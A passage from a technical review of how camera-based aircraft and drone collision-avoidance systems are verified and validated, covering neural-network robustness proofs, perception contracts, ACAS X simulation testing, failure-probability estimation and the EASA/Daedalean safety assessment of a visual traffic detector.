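A printed patch can change a few pixels completely, so a proof that limits the change in every pixel to 0.0008 does not cover it. A verifier could let the pixels under the patch take any value and keep the rest fixed. For a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in a greyscale image, only nine inputs would vary, which should be easier to verify than letting every pixel vary. But the proof would have to cover every position of the patch, and it would not apply to larger patches.

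A robust output can also be wrong. A detector that never reports an aircraft meets the definition of robustness, because no small change to the image alters its output. If ViSafe misses an intruder against trees, a proof that its output is stable would only confirm that it still misses the intruder when the image changes slightly. Cohen and colleagues avoid this weakness by comparing each predicted box with the true one, but this works only for labelled images.

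A flying system constantly receives new, unlabelled images. The 2025 certifier study describes a way to check each output as it occurs, with little computation, using limits on how much a network's scores can change when its input changes. Suppose no score can change by more than 10 times the size of the change in the input, and "aircraft" leads "background" by 0.4. A change smaller than 0.02 can move each score by less than 0.2, so it can't reverse the answer. This check could run in flight, but it doesn't test whether the answer is correct, so it could also certify a wrong one.

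### Letting a generator stand in for the camera

One way to cover realistic variation is to describe an image by the few factors that produce it instead of by its millions of pixels. A generative model is a network that creates images from a short list of numbers. Joining it to the network under test forms a larger network with only a few inputs, and a verifier can divide the range of those inputs into small regions as it would for ACAS sXu.

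In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz and colleagues did this for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway. According to Ladner and colleagues, the combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. A later benchmark tests whether a network of this kind stays close to a set of simple linear formulas. In 2026, nine tools settled all 60 cases, proving 59 and disproving one. This property helps in analysing the controller but doesn't by itself prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

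Another benchmark comes closer to the range errors that matter in detect and avoid. One network generates an image of a vehicle at a given distance ahead, as seen from a car, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays near the true value for every input within small bounds. The best tools proved this in 8 of 21 cases, disproved it in 12 and left one unsettled. The images are only 32 or 64 pixels across, though the combined networks have up to 68 million parameters.

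All these results assume that the generator can produce every picture the camera might take. If it learned only from clear days, the proof does not cover fog. For an aircraft detector, the generator would also have to reproduce the blur, sensor noise and background around an object 14 pixels wide. Wu and colleagues found large differences between simulated and real images of aircraft, which suggests that this would be difficult. A verifier cannot check the assumption because it has no access to real images, so engineers would have to compare the generator's output with images from real flights.

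### Contracts on perception error

Another approach leaves the pixels out of the proof altogether. A perception contract is a stated limit on how wrong the perception system may be in each situation. For range, it might require that

$$|\hat r - r| \le 0.15\,r$$

where $r$ is the true range and $\hat r$ the estimate. A detection requirement has to accompany it, since an error limit means nothing when the system reports no aircraft. The contract might therefore demand at least one detection per second for every intruder within 700 m.

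A simple example shows how such a contract supports a proof. Suppose the ownship starts its manoeuvre when the estimated range falls to 600 m and needs ten seconds to get clear. If the estimate is 15% too high, the true range is 600/1.15, or 522 m. At a closing speed of 40 m/s, that leaves 13 seconds, or 12 if the latest detection came a second late, so the manoeuvre finishes in time in every case the contract allows. At 85 m/s, only six seconds remain even with no delay, and the proof fails.

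Reachability analysis extends this calculation to turning aircraft and changing instructions. For each cell, the program widens the intruder's position by the permitted error, finds every instruction the avoidance network could give in that region, and moves both aircraft forward as before. Larger errors allow more instructions, so the set of reachable states grows. In the ACAS sXu analysis, a turn-rate error of 0.2° per second was enough to make the main proof fail. An error of 15%, which is 105 m at a range of 700 m, would probably require the ownship to act much earlier or keep a wider separation.

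A contract sets a maximum error, unlike the error model of Corso and colleagues, which gives probabilities. AirTrack's published range accuracy would not be enough for a contract, because its 15% figure is a median and up to half of the errors could have been larger.

The proof holds only while the detector meets its contract, and no verifier can yet establish such a contract for a full-sized aircraft detector, so developers would have to rely on tests. If a detector met the contract throughout 3,000 independent encounters, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it breaks the contract in fewer than about 0.1% of similar encounters. The closed-loop guarantee would then also be probabilistic and limited to the tested conditions. The Canadian camera would have failed the detection requirement with every below-horizon intruder that came within 700 m.

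## How the ACAS X collision avoidance system was validated, and what a camera adds

Developers who must rely on tests instead of proofs can use ACAS X as an example of how much testing a collision avoidance system needs before regulators accept it. RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018 as the next standard after TCAS. Most of the published evidence concerns ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, which finds other aircraft by radio and uses no camera.

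### The cost table and its variants

The avoidance logic in ACAS X is a table of costs. Its developers calculated the costs by working backwards through a Markov decision process. Corso and colleagues did the same for perception errors, but in ACAS X the actions are instructions to climb or descend. The developers assigned a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. They also allowed for random accelerations by the intruder and delays in the pilot's response.

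In flight, the tracker supplies a set of possible positions and speeds for the intruder, each with a probability. For each instruction, ACAS X averages the cost over this set, weighted by probability, and selects the instruction with the lowest average. Suppose the intruder is above the ownship with probability 0.7 and below it with probability 0.3. If climbing has a cost of 10 when the intruder is above and 2 when it is below, and descending has a cost of 2 when it is above and 10 when it is below, the average cost is 7.6 for climbing and 4.4 for descending, so ACAS X selects the descent.

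ACAS Xa gives only vertical instructions. According to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, the versions for drones (ACAS Xu and the smaller ACAS sXu) and for rotorcraft (ACAS Xr) use gentler climbs and descents and compensate with turns.

### Encounters drawn from radar

To estimate collision risk, engineers need simulated encounters that resemble real traffic. For ACAS X, researchers built encounter models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They picked out close encounters between aircraft and fitted two linked probability models to them, one for the starting situation and one for how each aircraft's motion changes from moment to moment. Both models include the dependencies between variables. For example, aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, so drawing altitude and speed separately would produce unrealistic traffic.

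When air traffic controllers are in contact with the aircraft, their instructions can affect both flight paths, so the model generates both paths together. For aircraft flying by sight, it generates each path independently. This second case matters most for a camera because it includes gliders, balloons and ultralights that may have no transponder. Modellers may have too little data on new types of aircraft, such as air taxis, and must then rely on expert judgement.

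*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of TCAS and a late version of ACAS Xa. The table shows the probability of an NMAC in a single encounter.

| Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM (US radar model) | 5,956,128 | 0.000218 | 0.000174 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.000436 | 0.000363 | 17% |
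| SA01 | 100,000 | 0.0411 | 0.0187 | 54% |

The simulations have to be large because NMACs are so rare. In 10,000 encounters from the US radar model, ACAS Xa would have about two, too few to show that it is safer than TCAS. ACAS Xa is about 107 times as likely to have an NMAC in the SA01 set as in the US radar model, so neither figure is its failure probability for encounters in general.

The developers spent 15 months alternating between simulating the system and adjusting it to balance collision risk against unnecessary alerts. In another set of encounters, ACAS Xa issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS.

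Katz and colleagues also cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both do and their pilots follow its instructions. These factors correspond to risk ratios of about 0.13 and 0.02. Earlier editions of ASTM's standard allowed drones a much higher ratio, up to 0.30.

### Searching for the likeliest failures

Random simulation measures how often NMACs happen but is an inefficient way to find out how they happen. Adaptive stress testing searches for them directly by controlling the simulator's random choices. In the ACAS X tests, those choices determined how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow.

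The program receives a reward if the encounter ends in an NMAC, and otherwise a penalty equal to the aircraft's miss distance. It also receives the logarithm of each step's probability, so an extreme swerve lowers the score more than an ordinary turn. Over many simulations, it concentrates on sequences that have scored well. It returns the most likely route to an NMAC that it found, though a likelier one may exist.

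Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18. They also found NMACs in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search was designed to cause failures and began from positions likely to lead to them.

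In several of the NMACs, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond. The pilot then began the ordered climb from below the intruder and flew towards it. In some three-aircraft encounters, conflicting coordination messages led all three aircraft to follow the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

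The researchers also ran ACAS Xa and TCAS in parallel, looking for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 flight paths that ended in an NMAC only with ACAS Xa and 39 that did so only with TCAS. According to Lee and colleagues, this work contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X.

### What the flight tests were for

The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, using only geometries in which the aircraft could stay safely apart. The team used these flights to correct the simulator and find faults in the system, and relied on simulation to estimate the risk. The flights could not have confirmed the simulated failure probability of 0.000174. Even if all 279 encounters had been independent and free of failures, they would have shown only that the probability was below 1.1%, at 95% confidence. Confirming the simulated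 value would take about 17,000 encounters without a failure.

A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations followed and led to changes in the tracker and in the traffic alerts, which warn pilots of nearby aircraft. RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publish the final standard, which includes the logic as computer code. Regulators then issue instructions to manufacturers and approve the installation on each aircraft type. Once in service, each unit broadcasts a record of every avoidance instruction it gives, so engineers can look for problems.

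Similar work on larger drones is under way. AVweb reports that Reliable Robotics has completed FAA-contracted flights of an ACAS X-based system around a Californian airport and shared the data with two RTCA committees. The article gives no collision-risk figures and does not mention a camera.

### What changes when a camera supplies the input

ACAS X can accept tracks from a camera, but Kapoor and colleagues describe the use of ACAS Xu with camera input as relatively unexplored. The existing validation doesn't automatically extend to camera input. Lee and colleagues stress-tested ACAS X with noise-free measurements, so they were searching for dangerous flying, not sensor errors.

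Engineers can measure the errors in radio measurements, model them and apply the model to encounters in many places. For instance, transponders report altitude in steps of 25 ft, and bearing errors can persist from one measurement to the next. A camera detector's errors, however, depend on the background, the position of the sun, and the intruder's shape and paint. The radar-based encounter models include none of these factors, and a simulator that only counts NMACs can treat each aircraft as a point.

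A simulator for a camera-based system needs a visual scene for every encounter, with conditions that realistically match the traffic. Pilots who fly by sight mostly avoid poor visibility, so sampling weather and traffic independently would put too many of their aircraft in haze.

Averaging over an intruder's possible positions doesn't help when the camera misses the intruder, because ACAS X then has no track to average over. Simulating the camera by drawing a new random error for each frame wouldn't be enough either, because a detector that misses an intruder against woodland in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

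Adaptive stress testing has this weakness too if the search treats each missed frame as a separate random event. It assumes that disturbances are independent over time, so it would greatly underestimate the chance of a long run of misses. A better approach is to sample the scene once per encounter and render every frame from it. The errors then come from running the detector on those frames, and the search needs a probability only for the scene. ViSafe's digital twin already feeds rendered images to the real detection software, so a similar simulator could support this search.

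In-service monitoring would also need to change. A drone that fails to detect an intruder gives no avoidance instruction, so it has nothing to broadcast. Engineers would need another record of the traffic, such as ground radar data, to discover the failure.

### How many encounters a claim requires

If a system fails in a fraction $p$ of encounters, the chance that it passes $n$ independent encounters without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%, this chance must be no more than 5% when $p$ is 1%:

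$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

The test therefore needs 299 encounters without a failure, or 473 if one failure is allowed. The same formula gives the upper limit of 39% for ViSafe's six above-horizon flights, since $0.61^6$ is about 0.05.

Flying 299 encounters would be a lot of work for a research group. Kapoor and colleagues report about 80 hours of flight testing, from which they published 17 encounters with ViSafe active. At that rate, 299 encounters would take about 1,400 hours, although some of the 80 hours presumably went to development and comparison flights without ViSafe.

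Showing that a system meets a risk ratio of 0.30 takes far fewer flights. If every encounter would end in an NMAC without the system, nine encounters without a failure are enough, since a system with a ratio of exactly 0.30 would pass all nine only about 4% of the time ($0.7^9 \approx 0.04$). But a system with a true ratio of 0.20, well within the limit, would pass all nine only 13% of the time. Developers would need a longer test that allows some failures, and separate tests for NMACs that the system itself causes.

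These calculations assume independent encounters drawn from the conditions of intended use. If a team flies 299 encounters at ten sites, and the background at each site makes the system either always succeed or always fail, the team has only ten independent results. Even if all ten are successes, the failure rate among similar sites could be as high as 26%. ViSafe's 12,000 simulated runs have the same limitation, because they all took place over a model of one airfield.

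Developers may also have to restart the count when they retrain the network. The new version can fail in scenes that the old one handled correctly, so the old version's successes are weaker evidence for the new one.

### Getting more information from each simulation

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations by running dangerous cases more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of conditions $x$ in real operation and $q(x)$ the probability of drawing them in the test. With $f(x)=1$ for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimated failure probability is

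$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i)$$

Suppose haze affects 1% of encounters, and the detector fails in 30% of those and never in clear air. The true failure probability is 0.003. A random test of 1,000 encounters would include about ten in haze and produce about three failures, too few for a good estimate. If the tester instead puts haze in half of the 1,000 encounters, about 150 fail, and each failure is weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 to correct for the extra haze. The estimate is still 150 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.003, but random sampling would need about 59 times as many runs to match that precision.

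The correction works only if $p(x)$ is right. If haze actually affects 3% of encounters, the true failure probability is 0.009, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. The tester must also sample every kind of failure often enough. If the detector also fails against dark woodland, but the test almost never includes woodland, the estimate will probably be too low.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, developed a way to choose test cases automatically. They applied it to a neural network that finds runways, not aircraft, in camera images. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway in the X-Plane simulator, and counted a failure whenever the network missed the runway.

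The method fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts where the detector will fail and how uncertain each prediction is. In each round, it picks three new cases to simulate: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one in a region of predicted failure. It favours conditions that are likely in operation, although this preference fades over time for the uncertain and boundary cases. The method then updates the surrogate with the results and repeats the process.

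After 333 rounds, or 999 simulations, the method had found 571 failures. To estimate how often the detector would fail in operation, the researchers divided the range of conditions into a 500-by-500 grid and added up the probabilities of all the points where the surrogate predicted failure, which gave a failure probability of 0.0058. At that rate, random sampling would have found about six failures in 999 runs. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's estimates were within 1% of the true value.

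Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends largely on the assumed operating conditions. They assumed that the approach angle was normally distributed around 3°, with a standard deviation of 0.5°, and suggest learning such distributions from flight data. The surrogate may also misclassify a small region of failures as safe if no simulation lands in it.

Detect and avoid would be harder to cover with a grid because it involves many more variables, including range, bearing, both aircraft's motion, background, sun and haze. Ten values for each of ten variables would give ten billion points. Moss and colleagues tested the runway detector on only two variables. They say that other forms of importance sampling can replace the grid, and that their method could extend to time of day and weather. In 2023 they were using the method to supplement the FAA certification of an autonomous cargo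 aircraft.

### The encounter mix can decide the result

Even very precise simulations give the wrong overall risk if the mix of encounters is wrong. In ViSafe's simulations, the risk ratio was 0.10 for intruders above the horizon and 0.91 for those below it. If a share $b$ of the encounters have the intruder below the horizon, the total is

$$R = 0.10(1-b) + 0.91\,b$$

With an equal split, as in the simulations, the total is about 0.51. If 80% of intruders are below the horizon, it rises to 0.75 with the same software. A developer could lower the published ratio by testing more encounters against the sky.

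The right value of $b$ depends on where the drone flies. Existing encounter models include the height difference between the aircraft, so engineers could use them to estimate $b$ over flat ground. In hilly country, they would also need terrain data. If they can't establish $b$, the only total they can defend from these results is the worst case, 0.91.

Even the figure of 0.91 depends on the simulations giving equal weight to every type of encounter and every combination of weather and light. The ratio for each height could be different in a place with frequent low sun or heavy cloud.

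### Why these probabilities don't cover an attacker

All these estimates weight each failure by how often its conditions occur, but an attacker can choose the conditions. The runway detector's estimated failure probability is 0.0058, but someone who could choose the approach angle and distance could match one of the 571 failures and make the detector fail every time.

A model of ordinary traffic and weather has almost no chance of producing an image of an intruder with a carefully designed pattern on it, so such images add almost nothing to the estimated risk, however reliably the pattern hides the aircraft. Running more simulations from the same model wouldn't change this.

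Adaptive stress testing can also undervalue the failures that an attacker would want. Lee and colleagues found NMACs in which one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards the other just before passing it. They considered these extremely unlikely because pilots don't normally fly that way. That is reasonable for accidental encounters, but someone steering a drone into another aircraft might fly that way.

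An attacker may need no more tests than the developer. If a system fails in 1% of encounters, an attacker who tries 299 random encounters on a copy of it has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, which they can then try to reproduce. A directed search would probably find one sooner.

Developers can still measure the risk ratio under a particular attack, for example by putting the same printed pattern on every intruder. The result applies only to that pattern, and an attacker can try many others and use whichever works best.

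## The EASA and Daedalean safety assessment of a visual traffic detector

Whether a system is safe enough depends on how often it fails, what each failure does to the aircraft, and how carefully the developer built the parts that can fail. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined the last two with Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing a camera-based traffic detector, in a study that ended in May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out the findings. The public version omits the fault trees, the assurance levels and the detailed analysis of the tracker, which Daedalean keeps confidential. EASA (2021) says it used the work in drafting its first guidance on machine learning, but the study doesn't require any regulator to approve anything.

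### The detector and its operating limits

The system has a forward-facing 12-megapixel colour camera on the aircraft's nose. Conventional software masks the parts of the picture that show the aircraft itself, standardizes brightness and contrast, and cuts the picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A picture of 4,290 by 2,800 pixels needs at least 54 tiles. A neural network searches each tile, draws a box around every aircraft it finds, and assigns each box a category (such as aeroplane, helicopter or drone) and a confidence value.

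The tracker is also conventional software. A single detection starts a tentative track, which the system doesn't report until the tracker confirms it. If the network then misses the aircraft in some frames, the tracker can extrapolate its path. About once a second, the system reports each confirmed aircraft's relative position, size and time to collision, with their uncertainties, and marks these values as measured or extrapolated.

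The network processes only one image at a time, whereas AirTrack compares two. Cima and colleagues chose this design to keep the part that is hardest to guarantee as small as possible, but it means the network can't use motion to distinguish an aircraft from the ground behind it.

The study considers two uses of the detector. In the first, it shows traffic to a pilot, who decides what to do. In the second, it sends the same information to a computer that flies the aircraft autonomously. In both, the detector supplements an existing system such as TCAS, and the operating limits are the same.

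| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Weather | Good enough for visual flight |
| Time of day | One hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset |
| Airspace | Classes D to G |
| Height above ground | 300 ft to at least 15,000 ft |
| Ownship attitude | Pitch up to 30° and roll up to 60° either way |
| Field of view | 220° horizontally, 66° vertically |
| Minimum detection distance | 10 m |

These limits form the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. They include the closest distance at which the system must detect an aircraft but not the farthest, and the published requirements give no detection rate or risk ratio. The limits also omit terrain, snow cover and the background behind an intruder. Background is the most serious omission because the Canadian camera and ViSafe performed badly against intruders below the horizon, in conditions that this table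 would allow.

### The W-shaped development process

Aviation developers normally follow a V-shaped process. On the way down, they break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system and component. On the way up, they test each component, each system and finally the aircraft against those requirements. This suits ordinary software because engineers can trace each line of code to a requirement, but they can't trace a neural network's weights this way because the weights come from training data.

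EASA and Daedalean therefore added steps for data and training in an earlier joint project, which turned the V into a W:

1. The developers turn the system's requirements into requirements for the network and its data.
2. They collect and label images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the candidate designs, the measures of success and the training software.
4. They train the candidates and use the validation set to pick one.
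5. They run that network on the test set and study its failures. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check its accuracy and speed again on that computer.
8. They check independently that they used the data correctly and that it matches the requirements.
9. They verify the network's requirements and then those of the whole system.

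Step 7 is necessary because the conversion can change the network's outputs. Developers may round its weights to 8-bit integers or remove connections that seem unimportant. Cima and colleagues advise making such changes during training and then measuring errors directly on the aircraft's computer. They estimate that a detector processing six 12-megapixel images a second needs about 10 trillion operations a second. Ordinary processors with certification evidence are too slow for this. Graphics processors are fast enough, but their proprietary designs are hard to inspect. The 2024 edition of the study added a previously confidential appendix on graphics processors, according to EASA's web page *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024).

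Step 5 has to show how the network will perform on new images. Cima and colleagues cite a classical result from learning theory, which says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the error on the training images and the error on new ones is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent training images and $d$, the VC dimension, measures how complex a pattern the network design could fit. They say that an object detector can have about 100 million weights. Even if $d$ were no larger than that, limiting the gap to 0.1 would take more than 70 billion independent images, about 12,000 times as many as in Amazon's dataset. They also accept bounds based on testing, and for a network this large, the evidence would have to come mainly from tests.

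A network can score well in tests even if it has learned the wrong thing. In an example from the study, which Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* also describes, a network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotors sit on a triangular pylon. To investigate such errors, developers can cover one part of the image at a time and see where the network's confidence falls. Cima and colleagues note that explaining why a network missed an aircraft is harder, although a miss is often the more dangerous error.

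### How serious each failure would be

A functional hazard assessment lists the ways a system can fail and rates the effect of each as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A minor failure slightly increases the crew's workload or reduces the safety margin, while a catastrophic one would be expected to cause deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. The first table gives the ratings for a system that advises a pilot. A "threat" is an intruder that could collide with the ownship.

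| Failure with a pilot | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| System stops, crew warned | Crew follow a procedure and look for traffic themselves | Minor |
| System stops, no warning, no threat | Lower safety margin; crew may notice in time | Major |
| System stops, no warning, threat present | Crew may not see the intruder in time | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, crew warned | Crew follow a procedure and look for traffic themselves | Minor |
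| Wrong guidance, no warning, no threat | Lower safety margin; crew may notice in time | Major |
| Wrong guidance, no warning, threat present | Crew may not see the intruder in time | Hazardous |
| System keeps running below 300 ft | False alerts from ground traffic during take-off or landing | Major |
| Video link to display fails | Crew can't confirm the target on screen | Minor |
| Display shows wrong part of video | Crew can't confirm the target on screen | Minor |
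| Traffic data missing from display | Crew get no alert to non-cooperative traffic | Major |
| Traffic data wrong on display | Crew get misleading alerts | Major |

These ratings assume that pilots keep looking out as carefully as they would without the system. If pilots come to rely on it, an unannounced failure could be worse than the table suggests. The rating of "major" for traffic data missing from the display also seems too low. When a threat is present, missing data leaves the pilot in the same position as when the whole system has stopped without warning, which the study rates as hazardous. The study doesn't consider missing data with a threat present as a separate case.

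The second table covers the autonomous aircraft.

| Failure without a pilot | Reason for the rating | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts stop, flight system warned, no threat | Aircraft must act to restore its safety margin | Minor |
| Alerts stop, flight system warned, threat present | Other systems may not find the intruder in time | Hazardous |
| Alerts stop, no warning, no threat | One intruder could now cause a catastrophe | Hazardous |
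| Alerts stop, no warning, threat present | Nothing else can be relied on to prevent a collision | Catastrophic |
| Wrong detection, error noticed | One intruder could now cause a catastrophe | Hazardous |
| Wrong detection, error not noticed | Aircraft could descend when already close to the ground | Catastrophic |

An unannounced loss of alerts is one level more severe without a pilot, whether or not a threat is present. A warning that the system has failed also helps less, because a computer can't look out of the window for the intruder as a pilot can. False detections become more dangerous too, because nobody checks the picture before the aircraft manoeuvres.

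The autonomous ratings need further changes before they can apply to a small drone. The study covers aeroplanes, helicopters and air taxis, which can all carry people. An empty drone that dives into an uninhabited field in response to a false detection may harm nobody, so an unnoticed false detection may not always be catastrophic. A missed intruder could still be catastrophic, because the other aircraft may have people on board. The drone might also have no other sensor for the camera to supplement. The system suppresses its output below 300 ft, and US and European rules generally keep small drones below about 400 ft, so it would give no output for most of the height range in which they fly.

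### From severity to assurance level

In aviation, the severity of a failure normally determines how rare it must be and how rigorous the development must be. Engineers express the required rigour as a design assurance level (DAL), also called a development assurance level. Level A requires the most testing, documentation and independent checking, while level E applies when a failure has no effect on safety. The usual values are below, though requirements vary with the type of aircraft.

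| Severity | Usual level | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 |

On this scale, the worst failures imply level B for the pilot's system and level A for the autonomous one. These levels apply to the function as a whole. Developers can sometimes justify a lower level for one component if an independent component would also have to fail before any harm occurred.

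The study's own assignments are confidential, but in an undated roadmap Daedalean aimed for level C for traffic detection. It planned level B only for a landing system that would control the aircraft directly in an emergency. Daedalean doesn't explain in the roadmap why traffic detection could be at level C when its worst failures are hazardous. The company may have counted the pilot's lookout as an independent safeguard, or the final hazard assessment may have rated those failures as less severe. Neither explanation would justify level C for a drone that relied on the camera alone.

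An assurance level describes the work done to develop a system, not how often the system fails. A team could follow every step for level A and still produce a network that can't detect aircraft against trees. The limits on failures per hour address this problem only if the developer estimates the failure rate correctly.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

All the study's performance guarantees assume that the images in flight come from the same distribution as the images used in development. The same conditions must occur, and with the same frequency. In Amazon's dataset, 19% of the aircraft are below the horizon, so a detector's average score on that dataset would be misleading for a drone that encounters half its intruders below the horizon.

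Cima and colleagues recommend an out-of-distribution monitor, which checks during flight for inputs unlike the development data. The simplest kind uses known quantities such as altitude, speed, location and time of day. Another kind measures the image's brightness, contrast and entropy, which is low for plain sky and high for detailed texture. The monitor should also calculate these values for separate parts of the image, because glare can hide an intruder in one corner while the overall brightness is normal.

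A more complex monitor can use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It rebuilds familiar kinds of image well, so a large error suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

All these methods reduce a tile's 786,432 colour values to far fewer numbers. Unusual numbers mean the image is unusual, but an unfamiliar image can still produce normal numbers. A snow-covered field, for example, might have the same brightness and contrast as an overcast sky. Processing can also hide a problem, because brightening a dark image returns its average brightness to normal without recovering the detail lost in the dark. Cima and colleagues therefore ask developers to calculate how often unfamiliar images get past the monitor. This is difficult because developers can test the monitor only on unfamiliar conditions they have thought of.

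In the hazard tables, a monitor that warns of a failure on an autonomous aircraft reduces the failure's severity from catastrophic to hazardous if a threat is present, and from hazardous to minor if not. A monitor is therefore most useful when it warns before an intruder appears. For example, it could detect that low sun is blinding the camera, and the aircraft could turn away or land. It would help less with a detector that can't see aircraft below the horizon, because the ground is in view for most of the flight and the warning would almost never stop.

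### Why a monitor can't replace a reliable detector

Cima and colleagues reject the use of a safety monitor as a general substitute for a trustworthy network. Some engineers want to accept a less trustworthy network if a simpler, well-tested system monitors it and can switch to a safe backup. ASTM's standard F3269-17 describes this arrangement for drones, but EASA did not recognize the standard as a way to meet its rules.

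One of their objections is that an aircraft in flight can't simply stop as a backup. A taxiing aircraft can brake, although stopping on a runway may itself be dangerous, but a drone that has lost its view of traffic may have to fly several kilometres to land.

Cima and colleagues' stronger objection is to the outside monitor itself, which would have to find an aircraft to notice that the network had missed it. If a monitor can do that reliably, the designers should build that ability into the detector. Even a perfect monitor would only reveal the detector's failures, without making them less frequent. They conclude that the network, tracker and out-of-distribution monitor together need a high assurance level, which an outside monitor can't lower.

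This reasoning is convincing for a monitor that uses the same camera images, but weaker for a radar, which can act as a second detector if it doesn't fail in the same conditions as the camera.

### When errors in successive frames are independent

A tracker can correct isolated errors, but its filter, such as a Kalman filter, works well only if the errors average zero, have a known spread and are uncorrelated from one frame to the next. The network's performance guarantee doesn't establish any of these properties, because it limits only the average error over all images.

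Cima and colleagues describe two kinds of error. In the first kind, the network fails on one image, but changing a single pixel would correct the result. The next frame is slightly different, so the network will probably succeed on it, and developers can treat such errors as independent. In the second kind, the whole scene is difficult or resembles few training images, so the network is likely to fail on the next frame too.

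EASA and Daedalean link independent errors to aleatory uncertainty, meaning inherent randomness, and persistent errors to epistemic uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. This link is unreliable because some persistent errors can't be reduced with more data. For example, a dark helicopter against dark trees may be impossible to see in frame after frame, however much training data the developers collect. Elsewhere, the study itself uses "aleatory" for systematic errors that better data can't remove. Developers should therefore measure whether errors persist instead of inferring it from the type of uncertainty.

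The difference can decide whether a system meets its safety target. Suppose a detector finds the intruder in 80% of images, and the tracker needs three detections in ten images to confirm a track in time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting two detections or fewer is

$$0.2^{10} + 10(0.8)(0.2)^9 + 45(0.8)^2(0.2)^8 \approx 0.000078$$

or about 1 in 13,000.

Now suppose that 90% of intruders appear against the sky, where the detector finds them in 88% of images, and 10% appear against woodland, where it finds them in only 8%. The average is still 80%, since $0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.08 = 0.80$. But while the tracker almost never fails to confirm an intruder against the sky, it fails 96% of the time against woodland, even if errors there are independent. The overall chance of failure is about 9.6%, more than 1,200 times the first estimate.

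If an autonomous aircraft meets an intruder on a collision course once in 100,000 flight hours, and every unconfirmed track leads to a collision, the first calculation gives 0.78 collisions per billion hours, just within the usual limit for a catastrophic failure. The second calculation, for a detector with the same recall, gives 960 collisions per billion hours.

A faster camera wouldn't solve the problem. If it took 20 images instead of ten and three detections were still enough, the calculation that assumes independence would give a failure chance of about 3 in 100 billion, but the second calculation would give 7.9%. The true chance would be even higher if the detector's errors against woodland also persist.

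Developers can check for this by measuring how often one miss follows another. After a miss, the detector would miss the next image 20% of the time if errors were independent, compared with 49% in the woodland example. Cima and colleagues also recommend averaging errors separately for different parts of the operating conditions. In this example, separate averages for sky and woodland would reveal the cause.

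### Checking the network's own confidence

The tracker and the avoidance logic may also use the network's confidence values, so these need to be accurate. A network is calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

For instance, of 1,000 boxes with a confidence of about 0.7, about 700 should contain the stated kind of aircraft. If only 500 do, the network is overconfident. Cima and colleagues cite research showing that modern networks are often overconfident. Developers can reduce this by rescaling the confidence values on a validation set, a method called Platt scaling, and then checking the result on test data.

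Like average recall, average calibration can hide a weak area. If 900 of those boxes are against the sky and 75% are right, while the other 100 are against the ground and 25% are right, 700 are right in total. The network would appear calibrated despite being badly overconfident about the boxes against the ground. Missed intruders are also a problem because they usually have no box, so the tracker receives no confidence value for them.

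Measurements such as range need an interval instead of a single confidence value. About 95% of a network's 95% intervals should contain the true distance, which developers can check on test images with known distances. To produce the intervals, developers can train the network to estimate upper and lower limits directly, or run several networks and measure how much their estimates differ.

Cima and colleagues also suggest treating successive images as repeated measurements of the same aircraft. This works only if the errors change between images. If the software assumes the wrong size for an aircraft, as the Canadian camera's software may have done, successive estimates could agree closely but all be wrong.

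### Almost nothing on deliberate attacks

The study mentions adversarial attacks only once, in a list of techniques that involve adding noise to an image. It includes no model of what an attacker could do, no attack tests and no defences, and it lists no failures caused by attacks.

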